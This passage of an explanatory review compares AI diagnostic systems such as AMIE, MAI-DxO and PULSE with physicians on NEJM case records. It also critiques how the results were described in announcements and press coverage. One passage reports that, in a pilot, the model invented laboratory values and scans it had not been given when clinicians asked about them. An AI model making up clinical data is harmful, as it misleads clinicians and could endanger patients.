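| Internal medicine (159) | 34.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| Neurology (42) | 31.7% | 36.6% | 51.2% | 56.1% |
| Pediatrics (33) | 22.7% | 33.3% | 30.3% | 45.5% |
| Psychiatry (10) | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

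The internists included the right diagnosis in only 34.6% of the internal medicine cases, barely more than their overall score, so their poor performance was probably not due mainly to the many cases outside their field. But internal medicine is broad, and a general internist may know little about a rare blood disease that a hematologist would recognize.

Search seems to have helped more in internal medicine than in neurology. This may be because physicians need some knowledge of a field to search it well, but the neurology gain was only about two cases. There were too few pediatric and psychiatric cases to conclude much. In pediatrics, physicians using the model got one fewer case right than those using search.

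### What the second attempt adds besides search

Comparing two lists by the same physician on the same case removes two large sources of noise, differences in physician skill and in case difficulty. If a physician misses a diagnosis on the first list but includes it on the second, something that happened between the two lists must have made the difference.

The improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the search engine. Physicians spent about seven minutes on average updating their lists in either condition, which gave them a chance to reread the case and notice details they had missed. For example, Dr. A might list lymphoma, tuberculosis and sarcoidosis, then return to the case and notice that the patient keeps parrots. If she adds psittacosis, an infection that people catch from birds, before searching for anything, the study still counts the addition as a benefit of search.

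To separate the effect of search from that of a second look, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians who reconsidered the case for seven minutes without any tools. Without that group, the 8-point gain reflects both effects together. Reconsideration alone is unlikely to explain why the model helped more than search, because physicians in both conditions spent nearly the same time on their second look.

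Eight points may also be too low an estimate of what search can do. Physicians tended to stick to their first answers, and McDuff and colleagues suspect that asking for an unassisted list first made this worse. In ordinary practice, a puzzled internist might open UpToDate before settling on an answer. Seven minutes is also a short time to investigate a rare disease.

The unassisted score may be a little low for a similar reason, since physicians who know they will get a second try have less reason to work hard on the first. The cases and their answers are also published, and the methods section doesn't mention blocking the journal's website. A physician who searched for an unusual combination of symptoms could have found the case. That would inflate the score after search, but it probably didn't happen often, since that score was only 44.4%.

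### Physicians who had the model's suggestions

The physicians who used the model still scored about 7 points lower than the model alone. They could ask it for its ten most likely diagnoses, so in some cases they probably saw the right answer and left it off their list.

Interviews with five of the physicians are consistent with this. They described discarding the model's suggestions that seemed wrong or irrelevant. A careful doctor should do this, but it doesn't count toward top-10 accuracy. One physician thought the model was most useful in simpler cases with telltale signs and said that in complex cases it drew conclusions from isolated symptoms.

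The result is a warning against reading the model's own score as a forecast of what doctors would achieve with it.

### Images and tables

The physicians had the patient's history along with any scans and tables of laboratory results from admission. The model accepted only text, so the researchers gave it the history alone, usually about 1,000 words. This text only sometimes described a scan or an important blood result.

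This most likely lowered the model's accuracy. In the lead poisoning case described earlier, high urine porphyrins pointed toward the diagnosis. If a record gave that result only in a table, every physician would have it but the model wouldn't. The model's lead over the physicians would then be smaller than with equal information.

It is hard to say how much the lack of images and tables affected AMIE's score, and McDuff and colleagues don't claim to know. Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 only the images and tables from 356 more recent Case Records, without the narrative, and its top ten still included the right diagnosis 40% of the time. Material of the kind AMIE never received therefore contains plenty of diagnostic information. But much of that information may repeat what the text already says, and o3 is a later and stronger model, so this result doesn't justify adding 40 points,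 or any fixed number, to AMIE's score.

The physicians may not have gained much from the images either. Internists normally read a radiologist's report along with the scan, so an unlabeled CT slice might not help them and could even mislead them. The laboratory tables were probably more useful.

The missing data also affected the physicians who used the model. In a pilot, the researchers found that clinicians might ask about laboratory values or scans that the model didn't have, and that the model could respond by making them up. So they warned physicians in the main study not to ask about anything that wasn't in the case text. The model might have been more helpful if it had been given the tables.

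The physicians had the same images and tables for both lists, so the images and tables can't explain the 8-point improvement after search.

### A model from 2023

The accuracy of Google's model is now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, Buckley and colleagues had found that o3, also working from text alone, ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 Case Records and in the top ten in 84%. The cases and grading differed, so the gap between 59% for Google's model and 84% for o3 isn't an exact measure of progress, but it is too large to dismiss. Newer models have since overtaken o3.

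Google has also built a later version of AMIE on its Gemini models to help manage a patient's disease over time, and describes another, for video consultations, that interprets visual and auditory cues. The score in this study came from a text-only PaLM 2 model, so it is weak evidence of how well either later version would perform.

Buckley and colleagues later used the scores of this study's 20 internists after search as their human baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than the internists' unassisted scores, but it still comes from generalists who spent a few minutes looking things up.

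The design is also still sound. Researchers could repeat it with a current model and few changes, giving the physicians and the model the same images and tables and adding a condition in which physicians reconsider the case without any tools.

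## The MAI-DxO study: generalists who had to ask for each finding

The physicians in Microsoft's MAI-DxO study started each case with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else, whereas the internists in the AMIE study read the whole presentation before listing any diagnoses. Microsoft's study asked the physicians for one final diagnosis per case, and they were correct in about one case in five. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI system, was correct in about four in five cases from the same series.

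These figures come from a preprint that Microsoft released in June 2025. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026, with a newer model and with physicians who could consult references.

### One case, step by step

Microsoft's paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, a set of 304 stepwise cases. A language model named the Gatekeeper holds each case record and gives out findings only on request. Physicians and AI systems can ask it questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. The visit and each test are added to a running bill at estimated US prices.

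The researchers printed one complete session, in which MAI-DxO worked on a case that NEJM had published the same day. The opening described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. She had thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels. The description ended by mentioning that her doctors had reached a diagnosis, without naming it.

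MAI-DxO first asked about the patient's symptoms. The Gatekeeper replied that her breathlessness had started two months earlier, that she needed three pillows to sleep, and that she had been thirsty and passing a lot of urine. MAI-DxO then asked for her medications, which included desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output. She had started it eight days before. When MAI-DxO asked why, the Gatekeeper replied that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone deficiency that leaves the kidneys unable to hold water. MAI-DxO then asked about scans, and the reports described abnormal tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

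At first, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can thicken tissue in these places. It ordered a blood test for IgG4, and when the result was normal, it moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list. In this rare disorder, immune cells called histiocytes build up in the organs and bones. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation common in the disease. All three supported Erdheim-Chester, which was the correct diagnosis.

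The Gatekeeper invented some of those results to fit the case. The scan reports and the mutation came from the published record, but the transcript labels the IgG4 level, the biopsy description and the leg X-rays as synthetic. Physicians and AI systems don't see these labels during a session. The Gatekeeper invents results because, if it replied that a test wasn't in the record, the diagnostician would learn that the real doctors had probably never needed it.

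An invented result can fit the diagnosis too neatly, though. Before ordering the biopsy and X-rays, MAI-DxO had noted what each would show if the patient had Erdheim-Chester disease, and both results matched. Ordering them was almost the same as asking whether the guess was right. The physicians used the same Gatekeeper, so they could have benefited too, but only if they had thought of the disease.

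In another case, an inexpensive question was more useful than expensive tests. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without Microsoft's system, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG for suspected antibiotic toxicity and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO first asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the admission, and the total cost was $795.

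Asking for each finding is closer to clinical work than reading a finished presentation, because the diagnostician has to decide what to find out. But the physicians still could not observe a patient. They typed requests and received text, which the researchers compare to consulting an "oracle" about the patient. A doctor who is good at noticing that someone looks frightened, or winces when they turn over, could not have used that skill.

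### The 21 physicians and their instructions

Microsoft recruited 21 physicians practicing in the United States or the United Kingdom. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The group's median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had between 6 and 24.

The physicians used a text-chat window and had the same opening case information and the same Gatekeeper as the AI systems. Their cases came from the 56 most recent in the collection, which the developers had kept hidden while building MAI-DxO. Each physician saw the cases in a random order and never learned whether an answer was right.

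The physicians could make only one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests at once. Sending several together did not improve the system's accuracy. When the researchers limited it to single requests on the 56 cases, it still got 83.9% right, and its average bill fell from $5,084 to $3,991. The limit probably made the physicians' work slower and more tedious.

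The physicians had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked. But the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which gave them some reason to move on from a difficult case.

The physicians were told not to use "external resources." The examples in the methods section are all online: search engines, language models and other internet sources of medical information. A physician could reasonably wonder whether the rule also covered textbooks and colleagues. The limitations section mentions that doctors normally consult both, but it describes the rule as a request to avoid search engines.

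Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), states more clearly than the paper that the clinicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or generative AI. It therefore seems fair to call this arm unassisted, although the paper should have spelled out the rule. The researchers wanted to measure what the physicians knew and to stop them from finding the published answers online.

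### Accuracy and cost

The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses, an average of about 36 each. They would have made 1,176 if they had all finished every case. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests, or about one request every 50 seconds.

| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
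| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' score covers only the 56 recent ones. The AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference doesn't explain the gap between the AI and physician scores. Most of those recent cases were also too new to have been in the models' training data.

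The best of the 21 generalists diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, twice the physicians' average. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate than that physician and spent less. So the AI systems' lead doesn't depend on a few weak doctors pulling the average down, although even the best physician was a generalist working from memory.

Physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was loose. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO spent about 20% less than the physicians and got four times as many cases right, so ordering too few tests probably doesn't explain the physicians' errors on its own. Their accuracy seems to have depended on which questions and tests they chose, and whether they recognized the disease when the results came back.

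The study doesn't separate the ability to ask for the right findings from the ability to recognize the disease they indicate. In the Erdheim-Chester case, a physician could order a biopsy, receive a description of foamy histiocytes, and still give the wrong diagnosis because she has never heard of the disease. Another physician might recognize the disease from that description but never think to order the biopsy. Each session would count as a miss, though a teacher would want to know which error the physician had made.

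The researchers call their costs first-order approximations, because real prices vary between hospitals, insurers and countries. They based the prices on US care, but some of the physicians practiced in the UK and may have had different habits about ordering scans. The costs also leave out the risk and discomfort of tests such as a biopsy from beside the kidney.

### Most of the gap was already there with plain o3

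MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play a panel of doctors. One tracks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis and one watches the spending. The ensemble version runs several panels independently and has another panel choose the final answer.

With only a simple prompt, o3 scored 78.6%, which was 58.7 percentage points more than the physicians. The ensemble led the physicians by 65.6 points, so the underlying model accounts for about nine-tenths of that lead. The panel added 1.3 points to o3's score with a budget and 3.3 without one. The 3.3-point gain wasn't statistically significant, but the ensemble's 6.9-point gain over o3 was.

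In 2025, o3 alone achieved most of the lead over doctors reported for Microsoft's system, using a simple prompt. Describing the system as a virtual panel debating a case therefore makes teamwork seem more important than it was.

The panel's larger contribution was to reduce costs. The budgeted panel kept its accuracy while spending less than the physicians, which answers the objection that the AI won by ordering every test. Plain o3 was open to that objection because it spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians.

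The version in *Science* shows the same pattern. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short prompt, at about $8,400 per case. The panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. It helped a weaker model much more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. On a new set of emergency department cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost.

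*GraphDx* (2026), by another team, compares MAI-DxO with a rival system on other sets of cases and reports less favorable results with weak models. MAI-DxO's diagnostic score was 8.05 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 5.38 with the smaller Llama-3.3, which the researchers took as a sign that it relies heavily on the underlying model. It also did worse on real hospital notes, where its costs with DeepSeek-V3 were $1,497, compared with the rival's $340. Developers usually know how to get the best out of their own system, so their tests of a competitor deserve some caution. But the poor result on hospital notes fits with Microsoft's failure to find a benefit on emergency cases.

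### Why 20% can't be set beside 33.6%

Unaided physicians scored 19.9% in Microsoft's study and 33.6% in Google's AMIE study, both of which used NEJM Case Records. The difference in scores doesn't show that Microsoft's physicians were worse or that its test was harder.

The 33.6% is a top-10 score, whereas Microsoft's physicians gave one final answer. A closer comparison from the AMIE study is the internists' unassisted top-1 accuracy of 15.9%, which Microsoft's physicians slightly exceeded.

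Their task was also different. In the AMIE format, a physician reading the case of the woman with lead poisoning, described earlier, sees that her urine porphyrins were high whether or not they would have thought to check. In a stepwise session, the physician has to order that test, and has to ask about dietary supplements to learn where the lead might have come from, and a busy generalist could easily do neither.

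But the stepwise format can also make a case easier, because Microsoft's physicians could ask for the result that settled the diagnosis, which the AMIE internists never saw. Anyone who suspected lead poisoning could order a blood lead level and have the answer a few seconds later. In the Erdheim-Chester session, the published record included the decisive mutation result, and the Gatekeeper released it on request.

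o3's own scores suggest that this matters. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of the full presentations that Buckley and colleagues gave it, but it got 78.6% of Microsoft's stepwise cases right. The cases and grading differ, so the 19 points are only a rough guide. Still, it is hard to argue that asking for each finding makes the task harder for everyone. More likely, it helps a diagnostician who thinks of the right disease early and hurts one who doesn't, which would widen the gap between o3 and a generalist.

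The physicians in the AMIE study were all US internists, while most of those in Microsoft's study worked in primary care and some practiced in Britain. Microsoft's physicians also had newer cases, from 2024 and 2025, and read descriptions of the scans instead of seeing the images. Given these differences, we can't tell from the two percentages which group was better at diagnosis, or what either would have scored in the other study.

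### From "generalist physicians" to "experts"

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that MAI-DxO with o3 reached 80% accuracy, four times the 20% average of "generalist physicians." The limitations section calls the physicians' result a "first-order approximation" and notes that generalists might refer such patients to specialists. Elsewhere, the researchers say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases.

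The paper's claims aren't modest throughout. One section is headed as an explanation of "superhuman performance," but its text leaves open whether the right comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team, which is odd under such a heading.

In the announcement, King and Nori go further, calling the 21 doctors first "experienced physicians" and then "these experts." They explain what generalists and specialists do, but they never say that everyone in the physician arm was a generalist. The doctors had a median of 12 years in practice, so "experienced" is accurate. But "experts" is misleading, because readers will take it to mean experts in diagnosing this kind of case, and a family doctor's expertise is in other kinds of patients.

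They also say that each physician had 5 to 20 years of experience. If the paper's figures are right, this is wrong, because a quarter of the group had about 24 years or more. The mistake doesn't favor the AI, since it makes the physicians sound less experienced than they were, but it suggests that nobody checked the description very closely.

King and Nori also write that the system solves up to 85% of cases and reaches the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The top accuracy and the lower cost come from different versions of the system. The ensemble that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the physicians' average, while the version that was cheaper than the physicians scored 79.9%.

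The post's title, "the path to medical superintelligence," describes a goal, and the post doesn't claim that Microsoft has reached it. The post does claim that AI's clinical reasoning exceeds that of "any individual physician" in many respects. The study can't support this claim because it tested 21 physicians, none of them specialists, so the researchers couldn't know how a rheumatologist would have done on the rheumatology cases.

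Coverage soon stopped mentioning that the physicians were generalists. Fortune (2025) reported that the system had diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians. Carvalho and colleagues, who object to the comparison, also use the company's description, "21 experienced physicians", without mentioning at that point that they were generalists.

### Criticism and the version in *Science*

Carvalho and colleagues complained in September 2025 that research without peer review had become the basis for "bold claims" that AI is better than human doctors. This was fair at the time. King and Nori had said in the announcement that they were submitting the work for review, but the claims had already spread. The work is now published in *Science*, so the complaint about peer review no longer applies, but whether the physicians were the right comparison remains open.

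The more important change is in the physician arm. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the journal's abstract, which gives accuracy on the NEJM cases as 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalist physicians. These physicians could use reference materials; generalists without them scored 22%, close to the 19.9% in the preprint. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, describes the materials as textbooks and online resources.

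This addresses part of the critics' objection, whether or not Microsoft meant it as a reply. The AI's lead is 61 points over generalists working from memory and 47 points over those with references, a large reduction that still leaves a large gap.

Letting the physicians use references also changes the multiple in the headlines. "Four times as accurate" is about right for 83% against 22%, the comparison without references, but with references the ratio is 2.3. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, makes the more defensible claim that the tool was more than twice as accurate as generalists. The ummid.com report with "up to 4 times" in its title gives both physician scores in the text, but the title reflects only the comparison with doctors who couldn't look anything up.

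The second set of cases is less weighted toward rare diseases. It consists of 325 patients admitted to the hospital from an emergency department, drawn from the MIMIC-IV-ED research database, with diagnoses ranging from common to rare. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. This lead of about 34 points was smaller than on the NEJM cases, as one would expect if part of the generalists' trouble with Case Records came from diseases they had never seen. However, these patients were all sick enough to be admitted, so the new set still provides little evidence about false alarms in people who are well.

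The cost claims have also become stronger and harder to follow. International Business Times UK reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a half and a third as much as the physicians'. Mediafax instead describes a configuration with about 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of the comparison systems. The panel with GPT-5 would still cost about $5,400 per case at its full accuracy, based on UA.News's figures. The best accuracy and the lowest cost probably come from different settings, as in 2025.

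UA.News also reports the objection that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this complex, and the study included neither. Adding references didn't change that. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), which summarizes an article in Futurism, also objects that an AI agent supplied the details from existing records, so nobody had to get a history from a confused or reluctant patient. This probably matters more for predicting how the system would do in a clinic than for comparing it with the physicians, since they had no patient to question either.

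Microsoft has continued to describe the comparison inconsistently. The abstract in *Science* again uses the term "generalist physicians" and notes that the results come from a controlled benchmark. But Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said of diagnosing very rare conditions from health records, radiology and pathology images, "we can do that better than humans," according to Mediafax. Radiologists and pathologists normally read those images, and the physician arm included neither.

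Microsoft plans to try the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use it alongside their standard care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions. Those doctors will presumably be able to examine the patient, call a specialist and look things up, which none of the 21 physicians in the 2025 study could do.

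## Generalists, specialists and groups

The AMIE and MAI-DxO studies both recruited generalists, asked them to diagnose cases from across medicine, and counted a miss whenever they failed to name the disease. Neither study let them refer a patient instead. A family doctor who saw the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, described earlier, would probably have read that she had thickened tissue around her heart and referred her to a specialist without trying to name her illness.

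The Case Records include cancers, infections, poisonings, inherited disorders and psychiatric illness, and no physician knows all of these well. If one group of doctors works on every case, most cases will fall outside each doctor's specialty. Assigning each case to a specialist requires many kinds of specialist and a way to match them to cases without revealing the diagnosis.

### One doctor or a hospital team

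In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's researchers recruited only generalists because the diagnoses were so varied. They explain that doctors normally choose between broad knowledge and deep knowledge of a narrow field, and that hospitals handle varied cases by combining the two. For example, a primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. The researchers ask, but do not answer, whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists."

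It seems fair to compare an AI system with generalists because both have to work on every case. Generalists are also the first doctors many patients see. If an AI system does better than they do at an early stage, it could shorten the wait for the right referral, even if it is no better than the specialist the patient eventually sees.

Some places also have no specialists. Microsoft's researchers say their results matter especially for clinicians in remote and under-resourced settings, where the realistic alternative to AI may be a generalist working alone. That is a sensible reason to choose generalists, but the rest of the study doesn't fit such settings very well, because the physicians and the AI could order any test they could name. A clinic with no specialists may not offer biopsies or genetic tests. To find out how much AI would help there, researchers would have to limit the physicians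 and the AI to the tests the clinic has.

The main objection to a generalist arm is that these studies give no credit for knowing when to refer, which is part of a generalist's skill. Suppose one doctor decides the woman has a rare disease infiltrating several organs and needs to see a specialist this week. Another decides she has ordinary heart failure and sends her home with a diuretic. Both are marked wrong because neither named Erdheim-Chester disease, but the first doctor has done far more for the patient. Researchers could also ask generalists where they would send each patient and how urgently, and score those answers too.

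Microsoft's researchers write that the best language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, but a comparison with generalists can test only the claim about range.

### The same cases at different levels of expertise

Researchers can measure how much the choice of doctor matters by giving the same cases to doctors with different levels of expertise. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared residents, junior specialists and a senior specialist with an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult endocrinology cases from hospital records. Each participant gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives, so the study reports top-1 and top-4 accuracy.

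PULSE uses a language model with extra medical training. It writes eight lists of possible diagnoses for the case, merges them into ten leading candidates, looks up research abstracts on each candidate in PubMed, and writes a final list.

| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 23.4% | 30.7% |
| Junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| PULSE | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Senior specialist | 65.9% | 82.9% |

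PULSE's top-1 accuracy was 34 points higher than the residents' and almost 9 points lower than the senior specialist's. For the same system and cases, Huang and colleagues could have reported that AI was more than twice as accurate as doctors if they had recruited only residents, or slightly less accurate if they had recruited only the senior specialist.

The PULSE study concludes that PULSE matched "senior specialists," but the comparison included only one. That doctor ranked the right diagnosis first in 54 of the 82 cases, and PULSE did so in 47. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25), but a test with 82 cases can easily miss a real difference of this size. One doctor's score also doesn't show how senior endocrinologists do in general, since another might have scored 50% or 80%.

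The paper lists eight residents and eight junior specialists, but the published averages are consistent with only five at each level. The other three at each level used PULSE from the start, so they probably never gave unaided answers.

The junior specialists' accuracy varied a lot. The most experienced, with six years in practice, ranked the right diagnosis first in 46% of cases. Another, with just over two years, did so in only 15% but included it among four diagnoses in 63%, so this doctor often listed the right disease but ranked another above it. The group had only five people, so replacing one or two could have changed its average noticeably.

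Expertise mattered most for the rarest diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. The junior specialists' accuracy fell to 25.6% on these, and their odds of being right were about a third of the senior specialist's. Case Records also include a disproportionate number of rare diseases, so the choice of doctor probably matters a great deal there too.

The evidence that PULSE, unlike the physicians, stayed accurate as diseases became rarer is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. PULSE's odds of a correct answer fell by an estimated 22% with each step down in frequency, compared with 31% for the junior specialists. Only the specialists' decline was statistically significant, but they gave five times as many answers, which made a decline much easier to detect.

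The study also doesn't include experienced doctors working outside their own field, which is the position a generalist is in with most Case Records. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, published in 2025, come closer. They recruited 28 physicians at West China Hospital in Chengdu, seven in each of four groups:

- physicians who had recently finished residency
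- attending physicians from outside hematology
- attending hematologists
- consultant hematologists

Each physician read the admission records of five patients with different rare blood diseases. They gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model and answered again. They answered a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

Before they had any help, both groups of hematologists scored significantly higher than both other groups. Yu and colleagues report no significant difference between the attendings from outside hematology, who had experience but not with these diseases, and the physicians just out of residency. Seniority in another field seems to have helped little with rare blood diseases. This is evidence for the critics' view that a median of 12 years in general practice doesn't prepare a doctor for a CPC.

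After the physicians saw the model's list, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The less specialized doctors had improved, while the hematologists had not measurably improved. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among residents. The three who used PULSE from the start had top-1 accuracy between 49% and 62%, compared with an average of 23% for residents without it. So the choice of physician seems to matter most when physicians work without AI.

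The hematologists in Chengdu may have had an advantage besides knowledge. The cases came from their own hospital, so some of them could have remembered a patient. The groups were also small, with only 35 first answers each, so a difference between them could stop being statistically significant without having disappeared.

The study is less useful for comparing AI with specialists. o1-preview had the right disease among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of 158 admission records. Yu and colleagues call this similar to the performance of the admitting doctors, whose diagnoses they rated as correct or in the right direction in 59.5% of cases. But they compared a single admitting diagnosis with a list of ten, and a doctor could get credit for a diagnosis that was only roughly right.

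### When a specialist adds little

Specialists had almost no advantage in a larger set of cases. On the Human Diagnosis Project, or Human Dx, an online platform, physicians and medical students write up teaching cases and solve each other's. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found 166 cases that a specialist in the relevant field had tried to solve. The 54 specialists were right in 66.3% of them and users from other fields in 63.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

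These cases were probably too easy to show what specialists know. An average user, often a trainee, solved more than 60% of them. An answer counted as correct if any of the user's first three diagnoses matched the case author's intended diagnosis or another on the author's list. If most doctors can get credit for a chest pain case, a cardiologist has little room to do better. Yu and colleagues used only rare blood diseases, and specialists clearly did better. CPCs are more like those cases, so a specialist arm would probably do noticeably better than a generalist one.

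It is hard to say how much better matched specialists would have done than the generalists in Microsoft's preprint. The gap between those generalists and the budgeted version of MAI-DxO was 60 points. In the PULSE study, the senior specialist's top-1 accuracy was 42 points higher than the residents' average. The studies differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but matched specialists would probably have narrowed Microsoft's gap a lot without closing it.

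Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, reviewed 83 studies of AI diagnosis published up to June 2024, 17 of which also tested physicians. On average, the AI models were right 52.1% of the time. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, which is effectively no difference. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference.

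In their meta-analysis, Takita and colleagues classed residents and other trainees as non-experts and doctors who had finished training as experts. By this definition, all 20 internists in the AMIE study and all 21 generalists in the MAI-DxO study would be experts. The finding that AI did about as well as non-experts and worse than experts therefore doesn't show that AI is worse than specialists, or what happens when a doctor's specialty matches the case.

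The mix of studies doesn't resolve this. Of the 11 with an expert group, five were in radiology, where the task may have little in common with working through a CPC. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of all the studies at high risk of bias, often because they used few cases or the models might have seen the cases in training.

The models are also old. The most common were GPT-4 (54 studies) and GPT-3.5 (40 studies). GPT-3.5 was clearly worse than the expert physicians, but some newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly different from them. The physicians' 15.8-point lead is over AI from around 2023, so it isn't a reason to doubt the results for o3 or later models.

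### Pooling the answers of several doctors

Doctors who are unsure often ask a colleague, but Google's and Microsoft's studies did not allow this. Barnett and colleagues estimated how much several doctors could gain from combining their answers, even if they never spoke to each other.

The researchers used 1,572 cases from Human Dx, each with answers from at least ten users. For each case, they randomly picked one answer to represent an individual, then formed groups of two to nine from the rest. Group members did not work together; a formula combined the lists of diagnoses they had already written.

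The formula gives 1 point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It then adds up the points for each disease, and the three diseases with the most points become the group's answer.

Here is an invented example, using the woman with lead poisoning from earlier:

| | Dr. A | Dr. B | Dr. C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead poisoning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.00 |
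| Acute intermittent porphyria | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Colon cancer | 1/3 | 1 | – | 1.33 |
| Hypothyroidism | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

Only Dr. C put lead poisoning first, but it comes first in the pooled list because all three doctors listed it. Pooling works mainly because doctors who get a case wrong tend to make different mistakes, so each wrong diagnosis gets few points, while the correct one gets points from several doctors.

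Barnett and colleagues found that individuals had the right diagnosis among their first three in 62.5% of cases. Groups of two reached about 75%, groups of five about 80%, and groups of nine 85.6%. Adding a second doctor improved accuracy more than adding the next three. When only the group's top diagnosis counted, groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases.

Even without attending physicians, groups of nine reached 82.1%. In the specialty cases, the combined answers of two doctors from outside the field scored 77.7%, compared with 66.3% for a single matched specialist. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, also found that pooling helped general practitioners.

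So a system that beats the average doctor hasn't necessarily beaten a few average doctors together. Microsoft could check this without recruiting anyone, because an average of about 14 of its physicians diagnosed each case. The researchers could score the most common answer to each case as the group's diagnosis. They already do something similar for the AI in the ensemble version of MAI-DxO. The AMIE study is less suitable because only two physicians worked on each case, but even pairs gained about 12 points in the Human Dx data.

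Pooling might help less with CPCs, though. If three of Microsoft's 14 physicians recognized Erdheim-Chester disease and the other 11 all gave different wrong answers, the correct diagnosis would still get the most votes, but not if five of those 11 said lymphoma. The editors of the Case Records favor rare diseases that resemble common ones, so wrong answers may often cluster on the same common disease. We can't assume that a group of generalists would gain the 23 points on these cases that groups of nine gained on Human Dx.

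### Groups of doctors and AI models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended the method to groups that include AI models. They used 2,133 Human Dx cases with more than 40,000 physician answers and gave the same cases to five language models.

Physicians and models often use different names for the same disease, so the researchers first matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms. They then scored each diagnosis by its position, as Barnett and colleagues had done, and multiplied that score by a weight for its source. Each model's weight was based on its accuracy on a separate portion of the cases. All the physicians shared one weight because many had solved only a few cases.

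Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five combined did better than 85% of individual physicians. But groups that mixed physicians and models did best. Adding a physician could improve even the combined answer of all five models, although the physician was usually less accurate than the models.

This happened because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. The correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in roughly a third of those cases, usually in first place. A physician who is less accurate overall can still help by catching some of the diagnoses the model misses.

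The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, all now well out of date. A stronger model leaves fewer misses for a doctor to correct, so adding a doctor may help less now. But the method is still useful for studies of newer systems because it tests whether doctors can improve on a model's diagnoses, which comparing their separate scores can't show. If a model scored 80% and a group of doctors 40%, the doctors could still be right about many of the cases the model gets wrong.

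### Discussion, referral and new information

Pooling doctors' separate answers is a poor imitation of asking a colleague, because the doctors can't explain their reasoning to each other and an expert's knowledge counts only as a vote. If one doctor out of nine recognizes Erdheim-Chester disease, that diagnosis gets 1 point, and three doctors who put lymphoma first can outvote it. In a conversation, the same doctor could point out that the disease often affects the leg bones and suggest an X-ray, and the others might change their minds. But a confident senior colleague might also persuade them of a wrong diagnosis, which can't happen when everyone answers separately.

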